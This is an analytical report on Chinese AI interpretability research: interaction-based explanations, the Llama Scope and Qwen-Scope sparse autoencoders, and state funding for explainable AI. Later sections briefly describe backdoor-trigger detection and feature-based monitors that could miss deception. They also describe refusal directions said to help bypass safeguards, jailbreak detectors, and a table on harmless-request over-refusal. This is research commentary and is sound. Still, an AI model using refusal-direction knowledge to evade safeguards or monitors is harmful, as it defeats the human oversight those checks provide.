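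Much of the argument depends on the factor η, which reflects how far positive and negative interactions cancel. Suppose the interactions of some order add up to 3 and the threshold is 0.1. If they are all positive, at most 30 can be salient, but if the positive ones total 50 and the negative ones −47, there could be 970. The proof does not rule out the second case. Zhang and colleagues have since replaced the three assumptions with two, that the average score rises steadily and that it changes smoothly, but their limit still depends on how much the effects cancel. They measured the cancellation instead of deriving it, and found that η exceeded 0.1 for 96.6 per cent of the language-model samples. The theorem therefore explains why salient interactions are few when cancellation is limited, but the evidence that it usually is limited comes from experiments.

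Ren and colleagues also describe functions with very many interactions. One outputs +1 when an odd number of inputs is visible and −1 when the number is even. Every possible combination of inputs then has an interaction, and the interaction is larger for larger combinations. Ren and colleagues consider such tasks unusual. That is reasonable for recognising motorbikes, but less obviously so for a language model checking a long calculation.

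### Whether the same interactions recur

Many of the same interactions matter across different inputs in a category, which would be unlikely if they were artefacts of the calculation. Li and Zhang collected the most frequent salient interactions within a category into a "dictionary" of 30 to 100 entries, which usually covered more than 60 to 80 per cent of the salient interactions in each input. In the 2026 experiments, 100 entries covered 83.0 per cent for a network that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, and 68.7 per cent for one that recognises motorbikes from 3D scans. Each input had nine parts, which allow about a thousand AND and OR interactions, so 100 entries picked at random would cover about a tenth.

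Li and Zhang also compared different networks trained for the same task. Between 50 and 95 per cent of one network's salient interactions were also salient in another, and the strongest ones overlapped most. For random sets of the same size, the overlap was usually below 5 per cent. A given interaction also tended to push a network towards the same answer on different inputs. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled training data or added noise to it, the interactions became less consistent from one input to another. These results are good evidence that the interactions reflect something the networks learned from the data, although most of the networks were small and did simple tasks.

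In June 2026 the group reported similar results for language models. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, gave the same prompts to open models including Qwen, LLaMA, Falcon and Gemma, and found 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. In one prompt, "strong" and "spatial" together raised a model's score for the next word, "variation", by 0.87. Lou and colleagues counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in two models and pushed the score in the same direction in both. Shared interactions usually involved few words and accounted for most of the final score. Those found in only one model tended to involve more words and to cancel each other out. More advanced models had more interactions in common.

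Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on common patterns of inference, and call the study a preliminary step. Less interesting explanations could account for some of the overlap. Language models learn from much of the same public text, so a phrase that is common there will probably affect all of them. The comparison also covers only cases in which both models predict the same word. In the 2026 overview, Zhang and colleagues used the word both models ranked as most likely. Models that agree on the answer are more likely to agree on what supports it, so the overlap would probably be smaller on prompts where they disagree.

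### Simple and complex interactions

The group calls the number of inputs in an interaction its order, and argues that low-order interactions are the ones that generalise to new data. To test this, Zhang and colleagues split a set of training images in half and trained one network on each half. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it also appeared in the second. By this measure, more than 70 per cent of the effect of single-input interactions was generalisable, compared with 32.75 per cent for six-input interactions. During training, the simple interactions first grew stronger and the complex ones weaker. The complex ones grew again later, as the network began to overfit.

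This fits the familiar idea that overfitting means memorising detail, and it could become a practical warning sign. But "generalisable" here means only that a second network learned the same interactions. To show that complex interactions cause errors on new pictures, researchers would have to remove those interactions and see whether accuracy improved.

The link to robustness is less direct. Li and Zhang summarise earlier papers in which the group used interactions to explain why adversarial examples work and why some transfer to other models. In one of these papers, the group examined twelve methods for improving transfer and concluded that all of them reduce the interactions between the small changes that make up an attack. A plausible reason is that changes that work only in combination depend more on the quirks of the surrogate model. However, Ren and colleagues note that these papers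 used a different measure, the "multi-order interaction", of which I(S) is a building block. The experiments on I(S) therefore do not confirm the robustness results.

Other papers use interactions to study changes to a language model. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) compares a model before and after some of its parameters are removed, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) examines fine-tuning on example answers. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) examines distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one.

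The most obvious safety use is in *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), which studies models that predict legal judgments. It sorts the phrases in a case into those that should affect the judgment and those that are irrelevant or forbidden, then calculates how much of the model's score comes from legitimate interactions. A model could reach the correct verdict and still do badly on this measure, a problem that ordinary accuracy tests would miss.

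### The problem of hiding a word

Three of the four numbers behind the +4 for "not bad" come from inputs with something missing. A network has no natural way to take in a missing word or a missing piece of a picture, so the researcher has to put something in its place. If the researcher covers a dog's head with a black square, the square becomes part of the input.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, show how much the choice of replacement values for hidden inputs can matter. Their example amounts to a function (p − 2)(q − 3) with inputs p = 3 and q = 4, which gives 1. If hiding p sets it to 2 and hiding q sets it to 3, the output is zero unless both inputs are visible, so there is one joint interaction of +1. If hiding either input sets it to 1 instead, the output with both hidden is 2, the separate effects of p and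 q are −4 and −3, and their joint interaction is +6. These four values still add up to 1. In functions of this kind, m wrong replacement values can turn one real interaction into as many as 2^m apparent ones. Ren and colleagues concluded that most existing masking methods were unreliable.

Their solution is to learn the replacement values that give the simplest explanation. They measured how much of the original interactions survived masking and how much new interaction masking introduced, expressed as a ratio where lower is better. On a collection of small colour photographs, the learned values scored 0.12, compared with 0.40 for the best alternative and 0.66 for black replacement values.

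In the example, the correct replacement values give the simplest explanation, but nobody knows whether that holds for a real network, where there is no correct answer to compare with. The reasoning would also be circular if researchers chose a mask to keep interactions few and then treated their small number as a discovery about the network. Li and Zhang mostly avoided this by using conventional replacements, such as the average value of each input. In the language-model experiments, the group replaces a hidden word with a vector intended to carry no information. The most useful check would be to repeat the analysis with several reasonable masks and report which interactions appear every time.

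### The problem of long inputs

Ten inputs require 1,024 runs of the model, and each extra input doubles the number. Zhang and colleagues describe 25 inputs, about 33.6 million runs, as intractable. To reduce the number of runs, they group pixels into blocks and words into phrases, and select about ten of these to analyse. For language models, people choose the phrases by hand. The rest of the prompt stays visible in every run, so interactions involving unselected words cannot appear on the list. This may be acceptable for a single sentence, but an agent's instructions can run to thousands of words.

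A separate line of research has pushed the limit much further. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that also hides parts of the input but tests only some of the combinations. It assumes that few interactions matter, which Zhang's group checks by testing every combination. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up that reduces the number of model runs, SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs. Exhaustive tests on short inputs could support the assumption that SPEX needs for long ones.

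Even a correct list of interactions can be hard to use. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) finds that SPEX's combinations of words and phrases remain difficult for researchers to interpret. The human annotations available for comparison only listed relevant words, so researchers could not use them to confirm how the words combined. This finding concerns SPEX, but a list of 100 AND and OR interactions is hard to interpret in much the same way.

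### Whether outputs reveal the computation

A short list from either Zhang's method or SPEX doesn't show that the network itself works with the listed pieces, because both methods can describe a network correctly while breaking its outputs into different pieces. SPEX uses a Fourier transform, whose terms depend on whether the number of hidden inputs in a set is odd or even. For "not bad", the transform gives a constant of −0.5 and terms of +0.5 for "not", 0 for "bad" and +1 for the pair. These reproduce all four outputs exactly, as do the interactions −1, −2 and +4. The odd-or-even function needs every possible interaction in Zhang's method but only one Fourier term.

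Two networks could give identical outputs for different internal reasons. One might have memorised the phrase "not bad", while the other had learned that "not" reverses the meaning of the word after it. If their outputs matched whichever words were hidden, their interactions would also match. Researchers doing a mechanistic study could try to tell the networks apart by changing the activity inside each one.

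Zhang and colleagues reply that interactions belong to the whole network rather than to particular neurons. They add that interactions, unlike individual neurons, carry over from one model to another, and may therefore be more fundamental. The first point is fair, but the second is inconclusive. Two pocket calculators can give the same answers with different circuits, so their agreement isn't evidence about the circuits. Elsewhere in the same paper, the group says more modestly that its explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function" of the network.

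The group has also applied the method to the intermediate layers of networks. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, by Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, extracts interactions from these layers and tracks which ones appear and which ones the network discards from layer to layer. This shows roughly where in the network a combination becomes available. It could help to distinguish two networks with the same outputs, but it does not explain how a network computes the combination.

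For safety work, the method is best suited to explaining a particular output. A backdoor trigger should show up as a strong effect if it is in the prompt and among the selected phrases, but the analysis cannot detect it otherwise.

### Readers abroad and in China

Foreign researchers have easy access to this work. The main papers are in English, several appeared at leading international conferences, and the group released code for both the 2023 experiments and the sparsity proof. Conference acceptance doesn't show that mechanistic interpretability researchers use the method, however. Their field has more clearly influenced Zhang and colleagues, who cite well-known studies of circuits and sparse autoencoders and define their own approach by contrast with them. SPEX and ProxySPEX show that other researchers are interested in the same mathematical problem, but this isn't evidence that they got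 it from Shanghai. Citation counts would be a better measure of the group's influence, and independent replications would be better still.

Huawei partly funded Li and Zhang's study, so at least one large Chinese company thought the research worth supporting. The acknowledgement does not show whether Huawei uses the method on its own models.

Chinese-language descriptions of this kind of work repeatedly use the phrase "first principles". In the slides *DNN中的理论可解释性* ("Theoretical interpretability in deep neural networks"), Duan Xueming (2024), a doctoral student at the Beijing Institute of Technology, presents game-theoretic interactions as part of a search for principles that people can prove, measure and verify. Duan lists finance, the military and medicine as fields that need reliable models.

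The group also uses the phrase in English. Zhou, Ren and Zhang's *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (2025) makes the same claim in its English and Chinese titles. Matching titles are weak evidence about whether the group's Chinese talks and articles contain more than its English papers. The English papers contain reservations that the slogan leaves out. Li and Zhang end their paper by conceding that it is "still hard to say" whether interactions are an essential explanation of a neural network.

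## Sparse autoencoders from Fudan University and Alibaba

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai and the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models study the activity inside language models, whereas Zhang Quanshi's group works mainly from a network's outputs. Both teams use sparse autoencoders, simple networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of active features, which people can then try to name. Their work is part of mainstream mechanistic interpretability and builds on the designs of similar autoencoders trained by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

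### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Most of the individual numbers have no clear meaning. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than the vector has numbers, so each concept corresponds to a particular combination of many numbers, called a direction, and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

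Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to find those directions. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, the vector x contains 4,096 numbers. According to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), in which the Qwen team describes its autoencoders, the encoder for each layer turns x into a list of 65,536 numbers, 16 times as long. It sets negative numbers to zero (the ReLU step below), keeps the 50 largest, or 100 in a second version, and sets the rest to zero as well:

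f = TopK(ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc))

Each position in f is a feature, and its value is the strength of that feature for this token. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the 50 survivors:

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

W_dec has one column for each feature, and each column is a direction in the model's 4,096-dimensional space. The rebuilt vector x̂ is therefore a sum of 50 directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, plus a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the difference between x and x̂.

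If the autoencoder could use all 65,536 features at once, it could copy x perfectly without finding anything meaningful. With only 50, it gets closest to x when each feature stands for a pattern that recurs in many texts. Researchers don't choose these patterns in advance. After training, they name each feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and often asking another language model what those passages have in common.

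Each autoencoder is simple, but a full set for Qwen3-8B has about 19 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself. The two matrices for each layer hold about 537 million parameters, and the model has 36 layers.

### Llama Scope

Five months after Concordia called Chinese work in this area relatively lacking, He, Shu and colleagues released *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of 256 autoencoders for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. The OpenMOSS researchers trained them at four points in each of the model's 32 layers and in two sizes, with about 33,000 or 131,000 features. Three of the points were the residual stream, the output of the layer's attention part and the output of its feed-forward part. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part processes each token separately. At the fourth point, they trained transcoders, which predict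 the feed-forward part's output from its input.

Anthropic had trained autoencoders on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features, and OpenAI on one late layer of GPT-4, with up to 16 million. Llama Scope has far fewer features per layer, but it covers every layer of a model that anyone can download. The closest equivalent is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, released two months earlier, which covers every layer of two of Google's open models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote that researchers outside industry needed a ready-made set because training one was expensive.

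The TopK design came from OpenAI. Earlier autoencoders had no fixed limit on the number of active features, and training penalised their total activity instead. On the layers that He and colleagues compared, TopK reduced the number of active features from about 150 to 50 and reconstructed the vectors at least as well.

To test whether the features were meaningful, the researchers had GPT-4o describe 768 of them and grade each from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). They also inspected some by hand and found that about 10 per cent were uninterpretable. The other 90 per cent may not all have had clear meanings, since a grade of 2 required only a broad theme. The manual check did not separate grades 2 to 5 because the researchers found the distinctions too hard to draw.

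A second test replaced the model's activity at layer 15 with the larger autoencoder's reconstruction of it, which raised the model's prediction loss by 0.162. In the usual units, this means that the model gave the correct next token about 15 per cent less probability on average. The autoencoder therefore failed to capture some information that the model was using.

### Attention and circuits

An autoencoder lists the features present at a layer but does not show how the model computed them. The OpenMOSS team has worked on that problem since early 2024, when it looked for circuits in a small model trained on the board game Othello. Attention is particularly difficult to explain. It is carried out by attention heads, each of which picks out certain earlier tokens and copies information from them. Some heads have an obvious function, such as induction heads, which help the model predict "Potter"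 after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text. Researchers cannot identify a function for most heads.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, suggest that superposition is again the reason, because a head can do parts of several jobs that it shares with other heads. They trained a replacement, called Lorsa, for the attention part of each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has about 33,000 heads per layer instead of 32, with 128 active for each token. Each head can write in only one direction, so its contribution is a single number. Simplifying how heads select earlier tokens in the same way significantly reduced performance, so each group of 128 heads shares one full-sized mechanism for selecting them.

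Their best example is the prompt "36+62=". Three heads carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way. The team found these heads by removing each head's output and measuring how the model's answer changed, so the evidence is causal and does not depend on giving a head a plausible label.

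They also used an automated interpretability score to compare Lorsa heads with autoencoder features in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. Lorsa did better in 6 of the 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. About a quarter of the units Lorsa learned were spread across several of the original heads, which supports the superposition explanation.

Researchers can combine sparse replacements of this kind to map how a model reached a particular answer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes the standard procedure, called circuit tracing. Researchers replace the feed-forward parts of the model with transcoders and draw a graph linking the input tokens, the active features and the predicted token. Whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct goes into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. A neat graph may therefore explain little of the answer, and readers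 need to know how much of the influence passes through these nodes before trusting the graph.

### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba announced Qwen-Scope in April 2026 and published the paper in May. The release contains 14 groups of autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Each group has one autoencoder for every layer of its model. There are 544 autoencoders in total, all trained on the residual stream. Six of the models are base versions that have not gone through chat training. Alibaba Cloud reports that the team trained the autoencoders on half a billion tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data.

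The paper's subtitle is *Turning Sparse Features into Development Tools for Large Language Models*. The Qwen team argues that researchers have mostly used features to describe a finished model and should also use them to control and improve it. The team tried several ways of doing this.

The simplest is steering, which means editing the model's activity while it writes. If h is the vector at some layer and d is a feature's direction, the researchers replace h with

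h′ = h + α·d

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. When a Qwen model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt, the researchers found a strongly active Chinese-language feature, number 6159, and suppressed it, which kept the answer in English. Strengthening another feature, number 36398, made the model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style. The researchers chose these two examples and gave no success rate or comparison with asking for the style in the prompt.

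Steering requires an intervention at every token, so the team also built the idea into training. They added a penalty for activity in the Chinese feature above its usual level when the text is in another language:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · excess activity

After ordinary fine-tuning on the larger of two datasets, Qwen3-1.7B produced unwanted Chinese in 0.81 per cent of its responses, and the penalty reduced this to 0.22 per cent. For Qwen3-8B the rate fell only from 0.96 to 0.66 per cent, and the baseline, another penalty method, reached 0.70. The team's penalty worked much better against stray Korean, which fell from 0.43 to 0.07 per cent in Qwen3-8B. The team says general ability did not suffer, but Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, dropped from 52.2 to 50.1.

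Another problem is endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck on the same text. Because this is rare, it seldom appears in the model's own trial answers, which reinforcement learning rewards or penalises. The researchers first tried to steer the model towards better answers, but steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and risked making the text less fluent. They then steered it towards bad answers, strengthening the repetition features in one of each group of trial answers so that the model would learn to avoid the result. Repetition fell much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested. The side effects were mixed. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 5.8 points on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 1.1 under ordinary training, while Qwen3-8B lost 2.1 points on an instruction-following test, compared with 0.6.

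The team also used features to detect toxic text in 13 languages. For each language it compared how often every feature fired on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless examples, selected up to ten features with the largest gap, and labelled a new text toxic if any of them fired. In English the best layers scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Features found in English also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. Using a tenth of the examples gave 99 per cent of the original performance. The researchers did not train an ordinary classifier on the same examples, so the result does not show that the autoencoder was necessary.

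The last non-safety use is finding which of the many benchmarks a developer runs are redundant. The team recorded the features that each benchmark's questions activate, and counted a benchmark as redundant if extra questions soon stopped adding new features. It then calculated the fewest questions each benchmark needed to rank 26 versions of a model correctly. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85, where 1 would mean that both put the benchmarks in the same order. This is a strong result, though the team did not check whether a simpler measure, such as shared vocabulary, would do as well.

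Some of the advice goes further than the evidence. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63 per cent of the features that the easier GSM8K activates, and the team concludes that a developer who uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K. But MATH does not activate the other 37 per cent, and the team reports no test of the reduced set.

### A better safety score from fewer refusals

In the experiment most relevant to safety, the researchers used features to decide what training data to write. They looked for safety-related features in Qwen3-8B that existing training examples never activated. They had GPT-4 write requests matching each feature's description, kept the requests that activated the feature, and paired them with answers, mostly from GPT-3.5, that refused harmful requests and helped with harmless ones. The new examples covered 99.74 per cent of the target features.

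They then trained the model on different mixtures and tested it with harmful and harmless requests. All the mixtures in the table included the same 50,000 general instructions.

| Safety examples added | Attack success rate (%) | Refusal rate (%) | Safety accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |
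| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic without target features | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic with target features | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

The paper presents the rise in accuracy from 71.75 to 77.75 as an improvement in safety. In every row, the accuracy equals 100 minus the average of the other two columns, so answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one count equally. The whole gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. The model did not become harder to jailbreak, and the attack success rate rose from 22 to 24 per cent. The attack and refusal rates are all multiples of half a point, which would fit 200 requests of each kind. If so, the rise in attack success amounts to four requests and may be chance. Fewer needless refusals are still valuable, because users and developers have less reason to weaken the safeguards of a model that refuses only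 when it should.

Alibaba Cloud advertises a roughly 15-fold improvement in data efficiency. This is the ratio between the sizes of two data mixtures that gave similar accuracy, one with 120,000 examples and the other with 8,000.

### How much the work is about safety

The Qwen team treats refusals and toxic text much like unexpected Chinese text and endless repetition, as faults that features can help fix. It does not use features to detect deception, hidden objectives or susceptibility to jailbreaks, which it leaves to future research. But Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope in the hope of making "more ambitious safety and interpretability research easier". This difference in stated purpose is weak evidence about which tool will do more for safety, because anyone can use either set of autoencoders for either purpose, and a company has a commercial reason to keep using a method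 that reduces the training data it needs.

*Qwen-Scope* ends with a social impact statement, which acknowledges that interpretability research still lacks sufficient safeguards against misuse. The concern is reasonable, because someone who can strengthen a feature linked to refusal can also suppress it. The statement then forbids using interpretability tools to produce content that violates "socialist core values", or to interfere with a model's capabilities except for scientific research. It also gives the project owner the right of final interpretation. These terms seem to allow academic tests of Qwen's safeguards, but a commercial testing firm could not be sure that they allow its work.

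Other Chinese studies of models' internal activity deal with safety directly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a preprint from Xi'an Jiaotong University on models that accept both pictures and text. The researchers found attention heads that respond to unsafe prompts and used them to build a detector that flags malicious requests before the model answers. They reported that the detector cut attack success rates from 80 per cent to under 5 per cent and kept the model useful for normal prompts. Attacks by someone who knew how the detector worked would be a harder test.

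In a second preprint, researchers from City University of Hong Kong, Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft found that a language model's refusals depend mainly on one direction in its internal activity, and that smaller directions correspond to related behaviour such as role-play. According to Concordia AI, the researchers claim that knowing these directions can help someone bypass the model's safeguards, which is the misuse the Qwen team refers to in its statement. In spring 2026, AI Safety in China listed further work of this type, including a Peking University paper on reactivating hidden safety mechanisms in language models.

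### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Critics of sparse autoencoders question whether the features belong to the model or are partly products of the tool. The list of features depends on the autoencoder's size. In Llama Scope, the larger version had a feature that responded only to Brexit, while the nearest match in the smaller one covered historical movements in general. To He and colleagues, this suggests that larger autoencoders discover new features rather than merely combining old ones. They also found that the older design and TopK produced features far more alike than chance would explain. The lists are therefore not arbitrary, but nobody can say which size gives the right one. They acknowledge that other researchers have found exceptions to the assumption that models store concepts as directions.

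A feature's name can also mislead, because researchers usually base it on the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and weaker activations may not fit. In a related case, the Qwen team had expected endless repetition and normal repetition to involve different features, but the same ones were active when a model repeated a user's question on request. Labelling these features "endless repetition" and training the model to suppress them might have damaged its ability to quote, so the team chose a different method.

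The best way to address both doubts is to change a feature and observe the effect. In *Qwen-Scope*, strengthening the repetition features made normal text repetitive, and weakening them reduced repetition. Suppressing the Chinese feature reduced unwanted Chinese, while suppressing an unrelated language's feature had almost no effect. These experiments show that the directions influence behaviour, but not that an autoencoder is the best way to find them. A researcher could also subtract the model's average activity on English text from its average on Chinese text and steer with the difference, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods.

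For safety monitoring, the more serious limitation is that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct some of the model's activity. If no feature captured how a model represented deception, a monitor that relied on features would miss the deception.

### What outsiders can check

The models and autoencoders in Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope have open weights, so researchers anywhere can repeat much of this work without asking permission. For example, they can look up feature 6159 and suppress it, or rerun the toxicity test, which uses a public dataset. Readers without the hardware can browse features on the *Qwen Scope* page of Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. In June 2026, however, they could not enter their own text there to see which features it activated.

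Outsiders have already checked some of these autoencoders. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how well released autoencoders, including those from Llama Scope and six from Qwen-Scope, reconstruct a model's activity. At the time of the check, the Qwen team had not published the cut-off it used to exclude extremely large activations from training. Most of these activations were in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, often at the first token of a text. A few very large vectors can dominate an average error, so an outsider who picks a different cut-off may get a different result.

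Open weights also let other researchers train their own autoencoders instead of relying on Alibaba's. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a separate set for the chat-trained versions of Qwen3, which are closer to what people use. It covers the attention and feed-forward outputs as well as the residual stream, and the training text is public. Qwen-Scope's training text is proprietary, so nobody outside Alibaba can retrain it exactly. Google's Gemma Scope has the same limitation, but the Fudan team trained Llama Scope on a public collection.

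The record does not show whether Alibaba uses any of these methods in its products. The Qwen team demonstrates them in experiments, mostly on models with 1.7 or 8 billion parameters. It does not claim that any has become part of the company's normal process, or describe a case in which a feature led Alibaba to delay or change a release. If a later Qwen model mixed languages less often, outsiders could measure the improvement, but they could not tell whether it came from the feature penalty, better data or something else.

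## Zhang Bo's "third-generation AI" and state funding for explainable AI

The Fudan and Alibaba teams look for parts of a trained network that people can understand. Zhang Bo, the senior figure in Tsinghua's robustness group, thinks researchers should instead build AI differently from the start. In 2020 he proposed combining the hand-written knowledge of early AI with today's learning from data, and called the result third-generation AI. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a state body that funds basic research, has a research plan with a similar aim.

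### How the first two generations fail

Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), define each generation of AI by what it uses. The first used knowledge, algorithms and computing power. People wrote down facts and rules as symbols, and a program reasoned with them. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, used rules derived from 700,000 master games. A person can follow this reasoning because every symbol has a meaning and complex statements are built from simple ones. But the method works only for well-defined problems in which all the relevant information is available, as in chess. People also have to enter most of the knowledge by hand, and Zhang and colleagues compare writing down enough common sense to the Manhattan Project.

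The second generation, deep learning, replaced knowledge with data. Training searches the functions that a network can represent for the one with the smallest average error on the examples. In theory, this function will approach the true one if the developer chooses the type of network and the measure of error independently of the data, there are a great many examples, and the examples are complete and free of noise. Real data never fully meets the last condition.

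The article's main illustration uses the group's own momentum attack. A network recognised a photograph of the Alps with 94.39 per cent confidence, but after ten steps of the attack it was 99.99 per cent confident that the picture showed a dog. In another experiment, a unit that the network used to recognise birds responded to one small patch of a bird's head. It also responded to altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses that contained a similar patch.

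Zhang Bo and his co-authors think better data would not fully solve the problem. In their view, deep learning picks up recurring fragments rather than meaningful parts such as a dog's legs, head and tail, and these fragments don't combine into a stable idea of a dog. They therefore want a third generation of AI that uses knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power together.

### Two designs and a plan to merge them

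The first of their two designs, the dual-space model, combines a component that processes vectors computed from pictures or sound with one that processes symbols. Knowledge from the symbolic component would guide the vector component until it could recognise meaningful parts of the input and pass them on as symbols. The meaning of a symbol such as "dog" would then come from what the machine had perceived or learned by trial and error, whereas in older symbolic programs it meant something only to the people who typed it in. The machine would need trial and error because nobody learns what eating or sleeping is from pictures alone.

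Their model for the symbolic part is Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson turned text equivalent to 200 million pages into structured knowledge, narrowed each question down to about 100 candidate answers, and scored the evidence for each, allowing for the reliability of the source. The vector part was much less advanced. A six-layer network from Tsinghua, trained to keep only a few units active at a time, developed units that responded to the outlines of whole faces, cars, elephants and birds, but it could not break those objects into parts.

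The second design keeps everything in vectors, because computers handle them quickly, and tries to repair deep learning from within. One of the group's repairs changes what the network learns to minimise:

total loss = task loss + λ · mismatch between features and topics

The topics are human-readable themes taken from text that accompanies a picture or video, and λ sets how much they count. Training then favours internal features that people can relate to words. The group had also developed ways to explain a network after training, such as finding the smallest part that reproduces a given answer. The article calls this "forcing" an explanation that may not match how the network works.

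Zhang Bo and colleagues recommend pursuing both designs and eventually merging them, partly because they aren't sure of either. Too little is known about the brain to copy it with confidence, and they cannot say how much deep learning would improve with better algorithms.

### How the proposal has aged

The article describes components and includes a diagram of how they might fit together, but it presents no working third-generation system. Later researchers therefore have no result to replicate and can test only its premises. Its criticism of existing AI systems has held up better than its proposed solution. In 2023, members of the same group could still fool Google's Bard and three other chatbots, although these were far more capable than the systems Zhang Bo had criticised.

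That gain in capability counts against the article's argument. In 2020, systems that answered multiple-choice questions about a textbook passage and its picture did only slightly better than chance. Chatbots now answer such questions routinely, and their developers achieved this mainly with bigger networks and more data rather than by adding hand-written rules. The claim that networks learn only fragments also looks too strong, at least for language models, because the Fudan and Alibaba teams found features for things people can name, such as Brexit and the Chinese language.

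Tsinghua's later work also departed from Zhang's approach. In STAIR, its 2025 method for resisting jailbreaks, the model reasons in words, but no separate symbolic program checks the steps.

Combining the two generations has an obvious use in mathematics. A network can suggest the steps of a proof, and a symbolic program can check each one against fixed rules. In its *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), which Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated into English, NSFC asks for systems that combine logic with deep learning to prove theorems automatically. People can trust a checked proof without understanding the network that suggested it, but the network remains opaque, and few tasks outside mathematics can be checked so exactly.

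### The foundation's research plan

The 2025 guide is part of a plan for "explainable and generalizable" next-generation AI methods. The foundation was taking applications by June 2022, for projects starting the following January, and has issued a call every year since. In the earliest guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022), the foundation criticized deep learning as hard to explain, easily fooled by adversarial examples, dependent on large amounts of data and computing power, and weak in its theoretical basis. It asked researchers to combine rules with learning to open the "black box".

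This sounds a lot like Zhang Bo's argument, and NSFC had helped fund his article, but the resemblance doesn't prove he inspired the plan. Other officials were making the same complaints at about the same time. NSFC's *2020年度国家自然科学基金指南引导类原创探索* (2020), a call for exploratory projects, already sought a breakthrough in explainability using the science of complex systems. The science ministry's draft list of AI projects for 2020, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, listed poor robustness and explainability among the inherent limits of neural networks.

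The plan has three core questions: how deep learning works, how to build explainable methods that transfer from one field to another, and how to use them in science. The table shows what the foundation said it would fund. Each total is the number of grants multiplied by their size.

| Call | Exploratory grants (million yuan each) | Key grants (million yuan each) | Integration grants (million yuan each) | Total (million yuan) | Attacks on AI, or AI safety |
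|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 (0.8) | 6–8 (3) | none | 34–44 | one of six exploratory topics |
| 2023 | 25–30 (0.8) | 6–8 (3) | none | 38–48 | part of a topic on privacy |
| 2024 | about 25 (up to 0.8) | about 6 (3) | none | up to 38 | one of eleven exploratory topics |
| 2025 | about 15 (0.4) | about 6 (3) | about 3 (8–12) | 48–60 | no topic |
| 2026 | none | about 5 (2) | about 4 (3–5) | 22–30 | no topic |

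The five calls add up to roughly 180 to 220 million yuan in direct costs, or $25 million to $31 million at the early 2025 exchange rate. None of them gives a budget for the whole plan. The total is modest by Chinese standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南* (2020), a single year's call for AI projects, budgeted 560 million yuan for 22 tasks.

### Safety, reliability or capability

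The foundation's stated purpose is to improve basic research and train more people to support China's "dominant position" in international competition over science and technology. Among applications, it gives priority to original research and to projects that develop new AI methods or promote their use in science. It does not mention protecting the public from AI in its stated purpose or in these priorities.

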